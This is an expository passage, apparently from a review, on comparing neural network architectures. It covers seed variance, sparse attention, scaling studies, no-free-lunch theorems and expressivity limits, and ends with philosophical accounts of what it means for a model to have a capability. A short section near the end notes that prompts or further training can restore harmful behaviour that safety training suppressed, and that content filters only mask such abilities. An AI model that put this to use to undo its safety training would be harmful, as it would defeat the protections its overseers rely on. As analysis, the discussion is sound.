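### The smallest size that ever succeeds

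In the addition experiment, greater size made success possible as well as more likely. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers in the first series and at two heads per layer in the second. Zhao and colleagues call this threshold the *minimum capacity* for the task. Most runs did not succeed until the models were larger still, so anyone who looked only at typical runs would have overestimated the minimum.

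Still, this minimum was observed in training runs and hasn't been proved. If none of 200 runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a firmer limit. It describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a certain number of layers, and offers this as a counterargument to the view that emergence is a mirage. On such a task, an added layer makes a new function available, however the task is scored. The example doesn't show that the jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM had the same cause.

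The counting task also shows that it matters whether a network grows in depth or in width. One-layer networks failed on longer sequences in every run, however wide they were. With four layers, success became less likely as width increased over part of the range, then more likely again at greater widths. The average score therefore followed a U shape, even though the successful runs kept getting better. Like the drop in the widest Mamba-2 networks, this dip must come from training, not from a loss of expressive capacity.

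### The same test with pretrained models

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained all the weights on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

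| Model | Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 0.5 billion weights | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion weights | Over 20% | Around 25% or above in all 80 runs |
| 1.5 billion weights | 10% | Around 25% or above in all runs |

These models scored near 0%, which is worse than guessing, because they didn't produce a valid option. The jump therefore mostly reflects learning the answer format and is little evidence of how models acquire knowledge. The clusters also appeared in the loss, where a statistical test on the 10% mixture rejected a single peak, but the distribution of loss on ordinary text had one smooth peak across the 80 runs.

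Every run in these experiments started with the same pretrained weights below the final layer, so the experiments don't show how much 80 separate pretraining runs would differ. The larger model also made five passes through its data, while the smaller one made only two, so some of the larger model's greater reliability may come from the extra training.

Size had a different effect on question formation. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from scratch with 80 seeds, on data in which 90% of the statements to copy were centre-embedded, a structure that favours the hierarchical rule. Three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70% accuracy. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%, which means they consistently followed the linear rule. The extra layers made networks more likely to apply some rule consistently, although a minority applied the wrong one.

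### Restoring attention patterns in an earlier checkpoint

If a skill appears suddenly and at random, something inside the network should change at that moment. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this change in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released snapshots from throughout training. They used ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights.

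In one task, the prompt contains a string of numbers and then repeats it without the last number. A model solves the task if it gives the missing number a higher probability than any other symbol. All ten runs at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million weights, solved it, while some smaller models never did. Runs of the same size solved it at different times, and larger models solved it earlier on average. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for most of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive snapshots of the model.

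Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether attention was responsible:

1. They took the first snapshot that solved the task and the one just before it.
2. They ran the prompt through the later snapshot and recorded how much attention each head paid to each position.
3. They ran the same prompt through the earlier snapshot, replaced one head's attention pattern with the recorded one, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
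4. They repeated this for every head, then replaced the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together.

The replacement recovered most of the difference between the two snapshots without changing any weights. In the repetition task, one of the important heads had learned to attend to the previous symbol and another to the symbol to be copied. Before the jump, both had spread their attention almost evenly. The earlier model could apparently already use the information but did not attend to the right positions. Tests on completing numbered lists and on working out which person a sentence refers to gave similar results.

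The evidence is causal but narrow. The researchers measured the gain on the same prompt they used to choose the heads, which tends to exaggerate the gain. When they repeated the selection with other prompts for the largest model, the sets of heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets, so the heads are partly specific to the prompt. The skills were also elementary, and every model had fewer than a billion weights.

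The ten-seed runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which described the same models as largely stable. On the benchmarks where the models beat guessing, only two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy for their size, and both had sudden spikes in the loss. Agreement between seeds on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two findings are compatible because a benchmark average combines many questions. Two runs can have the same average but get different questions right, and a single skill can appear with some seeds and not others without changing the average much.

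### Why sparse attention patterns are hard to find

An attention pattern is *sparse* when a head puts nearly all its weight on a few positions. Baherwani and colleagues studied the difficulty of learning such patterns with a task whose correct pattern they knew. The network reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more. Each new bit is the parity of three of the original bits, whose positions stay fixed throughout training. For instance, the fourth new bit might always be the parity of bits 2, 7 and 11.

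There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16. As in the earlier parity problem with uniform inputs, finding two of the three correct positions does not reduce the loss. The loss therefore stays flat for a long time, then drops suddenly when the network learns all three positions for one output bit. Networks trained with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders.

The difficulty grew with the number of possible patterns. With 8 input bits, the transformer learned the task regardless of how many bits were relevant. With 16, patterns that used about half the bits were hardest, and there are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits from 16. With 32, training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them. When every bit matters, the network's initial attention, which is spread evenly across the bits, is already the right pattern.

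Longer inputs can make even a simple pattern hard to find. In a second task, each symbol in a row depends on three neighbouring symbols in the previous row. Transformers learned this quickly with short rows, took longer as the rows grew, and made no progress in 10,000 training steps when a row had 512 symbols. A likely reason is that attention spread evenly over 1,000 positions gives the three relevant symbols only 0.3% of the weight, so they barely affect the output or the gradient. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, d'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar plateau in a simpler task, in which the network must pick one relevant token out of a sequence.

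When Baherwani and colleagues biased the attention towards the correct positions, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every row length. The models had therefore failed on long rows because they didn't learn the correct attention pattern in the time allowed. The architecture could compute the function, and the rest of the task was comparatively easy to learn.

This may also be why larger models succeed more often. Adding heads lowered the final loss on both tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern separately. If each head had an independent 5% chance of finding the right pattern, at least one would succeed 34% of the time with 8 heads and 81% of the time with 32. Heads in a real network train together, so their chances aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a gradual increase in size could raise the odds of success without adding a new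 function.

Extra layers had a less consistent effect. A one-layer transformer reliably solved the parity task, while networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to do so in 10,000 steps. On a version of the second task in which the network had to infer the rule from earlier rows, one layer was not enough and each increase in depth helped. A network can therefore be made larger in different ways, and adding layers can make one task possible and another harder to learn.

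### Do architectures keep their order as they grow?

If the chance of success rises faster with size for one architecture than for another, a comparison at one size may not hold at the next. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) pretrained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on language tests. The table gives four of the architectures' scores on GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tests. The sizes listed are for the standard transformer, and those of the other three are roughly similar.

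| Size | Standard transformer | With gated feed-forward layers | Evolved Transformer | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 69.3 | 70.5 | 69.6 | not reported |
| 60 million | 78.1 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 65.4 |
| 223 million | 83.8 | 84.6 | 83.0 | 64.4 |
| 738 million | 86.4 | 84.2 | 86.2 | 52.2 |
| 2.9 billion | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.0 | 57.3 |

Tay and colleagues conclude that the best architecture changes with size, and that the standard transformer improves most reliably with more compute even where it isn't the best. Some of the changes in ranking are only weak evidence for the first claim. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, led by only 0.3 points at the smallest size, which could easily be chance. The gated version led more consistently at the three smaller sizes, but on a harder set of tests it was ahead again at the largest size.

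MLP-Mixer replaces attention with learned mixing weights that are the same for every input. The widening gap between it and the transformer is too large to dismiss. But the comparison may not have been a fair test of what a large MLP-Mixer can learn, because Tay and colleagues used the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule for every architecture.

Which architecture learns best also depends on the task. On Baherwani and colleagues' parity task, MLP-Mixer learned much faster than a transformer, and with 32 input bits it was the only tested architecture that made progress. The relevant positions never change in that task, which suits MLP-Mixer's fixed mixing weights. The transformer did better on the task with neighbouring symbols, probably because MLP-Mixer has to learn the same local pattern separately at every position.

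Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers on text and tuned the learning rate for each. The transformer was ahead throughout, and its lead grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Removing several improvements made to the transformer since 2017 increased the compute needed by a roughly constant factor at every size. A small experiment can therefore measure the value of some design changes accurately and greatly underestimate others. The largest network had only 29 million weights, so the growth of the gap beyond that size is an extrapolation.

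Not all recurrent networks scale as poorly as the LSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, in 672 runs with 80 million to 7 billion weights. Across almost five orders of magnitude of training compute, xLSTM had a lower loss than transformers trained with the same compute. There is reason for caution about the size of this lead, because three of the five authors work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM, and both architectures used a training recipe adapted from an earlier xLSTM model.

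The lead also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Attention requires a lot of compute on long inputs, and most of these runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the same compute could train a larger xLSTM than transformer. When Beck and colleagues plotted the best model for each compute budget by its number of weights, both architectures fell close to a single line. At equal size, the two predicted text about equally well, but the xLSTM took less compute to train.

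Models with similar pretraining loss can have different skills. In experiments by Tay and colleagues, the largest Funnel Transformer, a design that shortens the input as it passes through the layers, predicted the pretraining text better than a standard transformer with 223 million weights. But after fine-tuning, it scored 79.8 on GLUE, compared with 83.8 for the standard transformer.

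## Can architectures be ranked apart from any training regime?

The results of comparisons between architectures have changed with network size, objective, learning rate and initial weights. Tuning fixed Mamba's poor recall, self-pretraining closed most of the transformer's gap to S4, and the two large studies of the Chomsky hierarchy ranked the same architectures differently on several tasks. A ranking independent of the training regime would have to hold under all such changes. Whether any ranking can do so depends on what it means for architecture A to be able to do more than architecture B.

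### Three readings of "can do more"

The claim could mean any of the following:

- **Under some regime.** A's best result under any regime beats B's best result under any regime.
- **Under a stated family of regimes.** A does better across a set of regimes that the experimenter fixes in advance, such as all runs from random weights with at most a million steps.
- **Under every regime.** A does better whenever the two architectures train in the same way.

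These readings can disagree even about one task. Suppose two architectures get these scores:

| Regime | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Short run from random weights | 55% | 80% |
| Long run from random weights | 70% | 85% |
| Long run after pretraining | 99% | 90% |

If architectures are ranked by their best score under any regime, A can do more, because its best score is 99% and B's is 90%. If only the two runs from random weights are compared, B can do more. Neither architecture outperforms the other under every regime.

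Taken literally, the first reading is hardly about training. A regime includes the starting weights, so one possible regime starts at the right weights and takes no steps. If that counts, "under some regime" means only that the right weights exist, which is expressive capacity. The third reading is too strict. Another possible regime has random starting weights and a learning rate of zero, and no architecture learns anything under it, so A can never beat B under every regime and can at best match or beat B under each one.

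Most experimental rankings are therefore of the second kind, and the family of regimes is part of the claim. The method of combining results is part of it too, because different runs of the same regime can also produce different rankings.

### The best run and the average run

Suppose architecture A solves a task perfectly with 3 of 10 seeds and scores 50%, which is chance, with the other 7, while architecture B scores 90% with every seed.

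| Statistic | A | B | Which is ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run | 100% | 90% | A |
| Mean | 65% | 90% | B |
| Median | 50% | 90% | B |
| Runs that score at least 90% | 3 | 10 | B |
| Runs that score at least 95% | 3 | 0 | A |

Raising the standard from 90% to 95% reverses the count of successful runs, although the networks are the same.

More seeds probably wouldn't resolve the disagreement between ranking by mean score and ranking by best score. With 3 successes in 10 runs, a standard 95% interval for A's true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. That puts A's long-run mean between 53% and 83%, which is below B's. A's best score will stay ahead unless B improves, because three of A's runs already produced perfect networks.

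A developer who can train several networks and keep the best one has reason to prefer A. If A's true success rate is 30%, the expected best score of k runs is 100 − 50 × 0.7ᵏ percent. This is 88% for four runs and 92% for five, so A becomes a better choice than B at five runs, provided the developer has a test that identifies the good network.

For a scientist, A's perfect runs are evidence that gradient descent can find the intended function, at least over the inputs tested. B's steady 90% is harder to interpret, because B could have learned a different rule that usually gives the right answer, such as checking the format of a sum and ignoring the arithmetic.

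### A proof that all learners are equal on average

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which Wolpert and Schaffer proved in the 1990s, is also an objection to ranking learners at all. It states that all learners do equally well on average over all possible tasks. A learner here is any rule that turns labelled examples into predictions for other inputs. An architecture together with a complete training regime, including the seed, is one learner.

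In its simplest form, the no-free-lunch theorem concerns a finite set of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1. The learner receives the labels of some inputs and is scored only on its predictions for the rest. Every learner's average accuracy over all possible labellings, weighted equally, is exactly 50%.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, prove a small case of a no-free-lunch theorem using bowls of oatmeal with three yes-or-no features. The same proof works for parity. Suppose a learner has the correct parity of six of the eight three-bit strings, all except 110 and 111. Those two strings can be labelled in four ways, all of which fit the six training examples.

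| True labels of 110 and 111 | Learner that continues the parity rule (predicts 0, 1) | Learner that predicts 0, 0 | Learner that reverses parity (predicts 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 1, 0 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A learner that predicts 1 for both unseen strings also averages 50%. Each unseen string is labelled 0 in two of the four cases and 1 in the other two, so any prediction about it is right half the time. The same holds for each of the 64 ways to label the six training strings, and therefore across all 256 labellings of the eight strings.

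The no-free-lunch theorem averages over tasks, not training regimes, but it still limits what any comparison of architectures can establish. If every task counts equally, a combination of architecture and regime that beats another on some tasks must lose to it by the same total amount on others.

Other versions need no average. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, considers learners that predict the next bit of an endless sequence. For any such learner, there is a sequence on which every prediction it makes is wrong. Another learner with that sequence built in predicts every bit correctly, so no learner is best on all sequences. But Belot also shows that, in some of these settings, for every learner there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and more. Some learners are therefore strictly better than others.

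### Real tasks are not a random sample

The averaging theorem's weak point is that it weights every labelling equally. If every labelling is equally likely, each unseen label is a fair coin toss whatever the training examples were, so learning is impossible by assumption. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that on this assumption, after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that Wolpert never justified the equal weights, and that critics can reject them without justifying an alternative.

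Lattimore and Hutter propose another weighting, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly doesn't. Simpler labellings get more weight, and each extra bit of program length roughly halves it.

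With these weights, Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learner beats 50%. Their learner predicts 1 whenever all its training labels are 1. The all-1 labelling is so simple that it keeps a fixed share of the total weight however many inputs there are, which gives the learner a small advantage. They rightly call the result extremely weak, since the whole gain comes from this one trivial rule.

A learner that prefers simple rules still needs good training data. For example, suppose the task is to label each of the sixteen four-bit strings with its first bit. If the training set is the first eight strings in numerical order, all its labels are 0, and the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight strings. If the training set is eight strings chosen at random, the simplest rule that fits is very likely to be the right one.

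Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real tasks have a simplicity that random ones lack. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings can be described by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Yet trained networks compressed the labels of most of the real datasets tested by far more than 20 bits. An architecture designed for images also did well on tabular data about airline delays and advertising clicks, and language models with random weights assigned higher probability to simple sequences of numbers. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible kind of model with a preference for simplicity can work in many domains.

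This is a good answer to the claim that no learner is better than any other in practice, but it doesn't rank architectures, because a preference that all neural networks share can't distinguish between them. Kolmogorov complexity is also an unreliable guide to what a given network learns easily. Transformers do well on Majority but have repeatedly failed to learn Parity for long strings, although both functions have short programs.

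Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply is that the theorem covers rules whose only input is data, while many standard methods also require a *model*, a set of candidate hypotheses that the user chooses for the problem at hand. Bayesian learning, for example, has no output until the user supplies a prior, which assigns a starting probability to each hypothesis. Mathematicians can then prove that the method does well relative to whatever model it receives. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains that this justifies the method only relative to the model, and that no model has an absolute justification.

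The dispute is still open. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that without assumptions about the task, there is no reason to prefer the predictions of a scientist who selects algorithms by cross-validation (testing them on held-out data) over those of one who selects differently. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider such statements misleading, because cross-validation has guarantees relative to the set of candidate algorithms and the opposite procedure has none.

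Their account suggests treating an architecture as part of the model that a user chooses for a problem. "Transformers suit tasks in which few answers depend on every symbol" is then a claim about one kind of task, and evidence from such tasks can support it. But the optimizer, starting weights and training data also affect which hypothesis a network favours, so a justification relative to the architecture alone would usually be incomplete.

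### Limits that no training can remove

One kind of comparison between two architectures, A and B, holds under every training regime. If no setting of B's weights computes a function, B can't learn it, so A can never do worse than B at learning that function exactly. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss two such limits, one for recurrent networks and one for transformers.

The limit on recurrent networks follows from counting. Suppose a network reads a list of m bits, then a query for the bit at one position. A hidden state of s bits has 2ˢ possible values, but there are 2ᵐ possible lists. If m is greater than s, two different lists must lead to the same state. These lists differ in at least one position. When the query is for that position, the network gives the same answer for both lists, so one answer is wrong regardless of the optimizer or training set.

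The limit on transformers concerns *state tracking*, which means following a sequence of changes to find the final state. For example, a program might repeatedly swap the values of five variables and then ask for the value of one. A recurrent network can update its state after each swap. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and no transformer can solve this problem at every length if two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve the problems in TC⁰, but problems in NC¹ may need circuits whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. When Merrill and colleagues published their study in April 2026, the two classes were widely conjectured to be different, but nobody had proved it. The limit on transformers therefore depends on an unproven assumption, unlike the limit on recall.

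Like transformers, the recurrent models S4 and Mamba can't track arbitrary swaps, on the same assumption. A modified version of Gated DeltaNet, a relative of DeltaNet whose memory can also decay, can track them. The modification doubles one term in the memory update. Ignoring decay, the original update can replace the stored values 3 and 7 with their average, 5 and 5, so their order is lost. The modified update can swap them, giving 7 and 3.

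Transformers and this recurrent design therefore can't be ranked by expressive capacity, because each can do something the other can't. A *hybrid*, which combines attention layers with recurrent ones, can do both. Merrill and colleagues prove that it can also solve a problem that neither architecture can solve alone. The input contains a list of bits, five pointers to positions in the list and a series of swaps among the pointers. The network has to output the bit that the first pointer points to after the swaps. A hybrid can track the swaps first and then look up the bit, or look up all five bits first and then apply the swaps to them.

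Merrill and colleagues' experiments agreed with the theory. On the combined problem with 128 swaps and 128 bits, the trained hybrid was essentially perfect with the modification but scored only 57% without it (guessing scores 50%). The recurrent network scored 68% on simple recall from 128 bits. Success still needed a suitable training regime, since the training programs for the tasks with swaps revealed some intermediate values.

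These proofs rule out a network that is exact at every input length, so they don't predict scores on short inputs. Rizvi and colleagues proved that a transformer with enough layers can track states up to any fixed length. Results about network size are more informative here. *Expressivity and learnability of sequence models*, an Oxford thesis, proves that transformers need exponentially more weights than recurrent networks for some algorithmic tasks, and that the reverse holds for others. Such a gap can mean that one architecture would need a network too expensive to build, whatever the training regime.

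### The case for expressive capacity as a guide

Merrill defends the stronger *expressivity thesis* that developers should make an architecture able to represent as many realistic problems as possible, as long as it remains trainable and can scale to large amounts of data. Merrill and colleagues argue that developers can leave the choice of function to the optimizer because deep networks already tend towards simple solutions. This is their answer to the traditional worry that a more flexible learner needs more data to avoid fitting accidental patterns.

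*Olmo Hybrid* tests this view at large scale. Olmo 3 is a transformer with 6.8 billion weights, in which three of every four layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers with the modified Gated DeltaNet and made small adjustments elsewhere, producing a hybrid with 7.0 billion weights. They pretrained it on about 6 trillion tokens, the same amount as Olmo 3. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its accuracy on the MMLU exam with 49% fewer.

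The table gives scores after pretraining and after *mid-training*, a shorter stage on more carefully selected data.

| Tests | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Hybrid, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
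| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The hybrid trailed the transformer on code and general questions after pretraining but led on both after mid-training. The change on code is especially hard to reconcile with a simple link between expressive capacity and performance, because tracking variables in code was the main example of something a hybrid can do and a transformer can't. The hybrid's mid-training also used a larger batch size than the transformer's and the data mixture from a bigger version of Olmo 3, which may explain part of its improvement.

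On a test with inputs of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method to handle longer inputs. With another method, the hybrid scored 85.0. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 was ahead. After a final stage of fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, the hybrid scored 10.2 on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 20.4 for Olmo 3, but led by 56.3 to 43.3 on a test of open-ended requests. Merrill and colleagues had reused a recipe developed for Olmo 3 and expect that adapting the data to the hybrid would help.

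Their smaller experiments are better controlled. They trained transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids at seven sizes, from about 60 million to 1 billion weights, with the same data and optimizer settings. They then fitted the loss with the formula

loss = E + P/N^0.22 + Q/D^0.22,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, P and Q are constants for each architecture. Q was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. To bring the last term down to the same value, the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens. The difference in Q was statistically clear only when all architectures shared the same exponents. For a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the predicted advantage in loss was 0.042, with an interval that included zero. Using one set of optimizer settings for every architecture also makes this a ranking under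 one narrow family of regimes.

Merrill and colleagues offer a theory of why expressive capacity would save data. They treat language modelling as a large collection of separate skills, each learned after enough relevant examples. They assume that a skill the architecture can't express takes at least as many examples to learn as one it can express, because the network has to approximate it with a large lookup table. Suppose one skill in ten is inexpressible and takes 100 times as many examples. With the exponent above, Q is 0.9 + 0.1 × 100^0.22, or about 1.18, times as large as it would be if the architecture could express every skill.

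The calculation shows that the explanation is possible, but the model assumes most of what must be established to support the thesis. It does not allow for skills that an architecture can express but training rarely finds, as was the case with parity for the simple recurrent networks trained with only yes-or-no answers.

The most direct evidence against the explanation comes from the same study. If state tracking is the source of the advantage, removing the modification to Gated DeltaNet, which badly damages its state tracking, should also make language modelling less efficient, but it didn't. At the largest of the seven sizes, the hybrid's average loss on a set of benchmarks was 0.669 with the modification and 0.667 without it, compared with 0.682 for the transformer. A hybrid with Mamba-2, which is less expressive, did worse than the transformer at 0.698, as the thesis predicts. Merrill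 and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and note that Gated DeltaNet may help for another reason, such as more stable training, or that even the unmodified version may be able to express things a transformer can't.

The study gives good evidence that this hybrid learns from text more efficiently than this transformer, but much weaker evidence that expressive capacity is the reason. *Theory of Neural Language Models*, a research seminar report by Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues, lists how architectures compare in expressivity and trainability among the field's open questions.

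### Morgan's canon and the meaning of "lower"

Such rankings also have a philosophical use. In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule that we should not credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one explains what it does. Morgan's dog could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched it discover the trick by accident and improve gradually, so trial and error was enough to explain the behaviour without assuming that the dog understood latches.

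This rule, now known as *Morgan's canon*, requires a scale of higher and lower processes. The Chomsky hierarchy looks like a good candidate because it orders machines by the memory they need. Suppose a bird learns to peck when it hears aabb or aaabbb, but not when it hears abab or aaabb. A machine with a stack could do this, but so could a finite automaton with a few states. By the canon, the experimenter should prefer the automaton as the explanation until the bird succeeds with longer strings that the automaton can't handle.

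The best argument for using the Chomsky hierarchy to rank architectures is that its levels don't depend on training. A finite automaton has less memory than a machine with a stack, regardless of how either was produced. Researchers can also use the hierarchy to classify what a network has learned instead of its architecture. For example, the Stack-RNN solved parity without using its stack, so a finite-state process explains its solution.

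The best argument against ranking architectures apart from any training regime is that researchers presumably prefer lower processes because they are more likely to be at work, and in a trained network that likelihood depends on both the architecture and the regime. A transformer, for instance, is more likely to learn Majority than Parity, although Majority is on a higher level. If researchers instead rank architectures by the levels they reached in experiments, what counts as "lower" changes with the experiment, as the reversals between the two hierarchy studies showed.

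The hierarchy can also favour an explanation that is lower but much more complicated. Every finite set of test strings has a finite automaton that classifies it correctly, so a strict version of the canon would never permit a higher explanation. A finite automaton needs about 2,000 states to recognize aⁿbⁿ for every n up to 1,000, whereas a machine with a counter needs only a few states and one number. An experimenter who prefers short explanations would choose the machine with a counter.

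A bias towards explanations in terms of lower psychological processes can also lead observers to underestimate abilities. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses a related problem for language models and cites a 2013 paper by the philosopher Cameron Buckner on Morgan's canon and the risk of unfair comparisons between species.

The hierarchy is easier to defend when "lower" describes the process inside one trained network than when it describes an architecture. But that process may not fit any level well. For example, the LSTM whose count drifted on long strings of aⁿbⁿ had neither memorized its training strings nor learned to count exactly.

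## Does fine-tuning reveal a capability or create one?

Pretrained models were better at retrieving symbols to the right of a query than to the left, and fine-tuning largely removed the difference. Fine-tuning may have brought out a skill the pretrained model already had or created a new one, and the accuracy after fine-tuning is the same either way.

The answer depends on what it means to have a capability, especially the difference between being able to do something and being able to learn it. Someone fluent in Spanish could probably learn Portuguese within a year but can't speak it yet. Similarly, a model that would succeed at a task after fine-tuning may be unable to do it now.

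For networks, this distinction raises the question of whether the model is still the same one after training. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a model with its architecture and weights, so on their account fine-tuning produces a different model. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and training from scratch, since both adjust weights from some starting point. Strictly speaking, then, success after fine-tuning shows only what the new model can do. But they add that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original model already had the capability.

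### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. This is a version of the *conditional analysis* of ability, which philosophers have defended for humans since at least the early twentieth century.

Harding and Sharadin offer their account as an improvement on a simpler one, which they think most machine-learning researchers hold implicitly. On the simpler account, a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt and method of sampling its output. But reliable success can be a coincidence. Suppose Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because the forgeries he receives happen to be the most worn. He is sorting vases by condition, and he would fail on a well-kept forgery. Their real example is BERT, an early language model that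 scored well on a test of whether one sentence follows from others. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and did much worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

"Trying" need not involve intentions. In their sense, a model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. They suggest a behavioural test with two parts: the output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to X, and should stay the same when the question changes in a way that doesn't. Take the question "What is 23 + 34?" and three models that all answer 57:

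| Situation | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Answer changes | Answer stays 57 | Yes |
| After an instruction to output 57 whatever the question | Answer stays 57 | Answer stays 57 | No |
| After an instruction to output a random number from 50 to 60 | Answer usually changes | Answer usually changes | No |

A model can pass this test with wrong answers. For example, a model whose sums were always one too high would still count as trying to add.

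To evaluate a model, Harding and Sharadin discard the outputs that are not attempts and ask how reliably the rest succeed. Suppose a model receives 200 addition questions, refuses 80, and gets 114 of the other 120 right. An ordinary benchmark would score it at 57%, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts. The evaluator repeats this under several background conditions, and the model has the capability if it is reliable under any of them. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence weakens as the share of discarded outputs grows. Six right answers out of six attempts would mean little if the model had refused the other 194 questions.

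An intervention can change how often a model attempts a task, how often it succeeds when it tries, or both. Worked examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task, whereas asking for intermediate steps mostly raises its chance of success when it does. Training a chatbot on human preferences usually makes it attempt harmful requests less often, but Harding and Sharadin argue that for most capabilities it leaves the chance of success per attempt unchanged. That would explain why a clever prompt or a little further training can bring the harmful behaviour back.

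The behavioural test doesn't work for some tasks, such as translation, where almost any change to the input should change the output, so there are few irrelevant changes to test. It also can't distinguish between two processes that give the same outputs in every situation. Harding and Sharadin therefore also allow evidence from inside the network.

### Candy, golf and content filters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reviews well-known counterexamples to the conditional analysis. The most influential comes from Keith Lehrer, who in 1968 imagined being offered a bowl of red sweets while having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If he tried to take one, he would succeed, so the analysis implies that he can. But he can't bring himself to try, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one.

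Harding and Sharadin recognize that the same problem could arise for language models. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could make a model attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, yet most people would say the training had removed the ability.

They mention a possible repair, which Mandelkern and colleagues proposed for human beings in 2017. It says that an agent can do X if some action is *practically available* to the agent and trying that action would result in X. The man with the aversion has no such action available. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that the repair doesn't escape Lehrer's objection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it leaves "practically available" unexplained. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability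 by the probability that the model produces the relevant text. Someone still has to choose a threshold, which can determine whether a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts counts as having the capability.

A good golfer who misses an easy putt is another counterexample. The golfer tried and failed, so the simple conditional is false, but the golfer still has the ability. Harding and Sharadin avoid this problem by requiring reliable success over many questions instead of success on each one.

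A related difficulty is *masking*. A crystal glass stuffed with packing material is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if struck. Harding and Sharadin compare this to a content filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability, but the model and filter together can't produce the harmful text. Anyone making a claim about a capability therefore has to say whether they mean the weights alone or the whole product.

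### When the format of a test hides a skill

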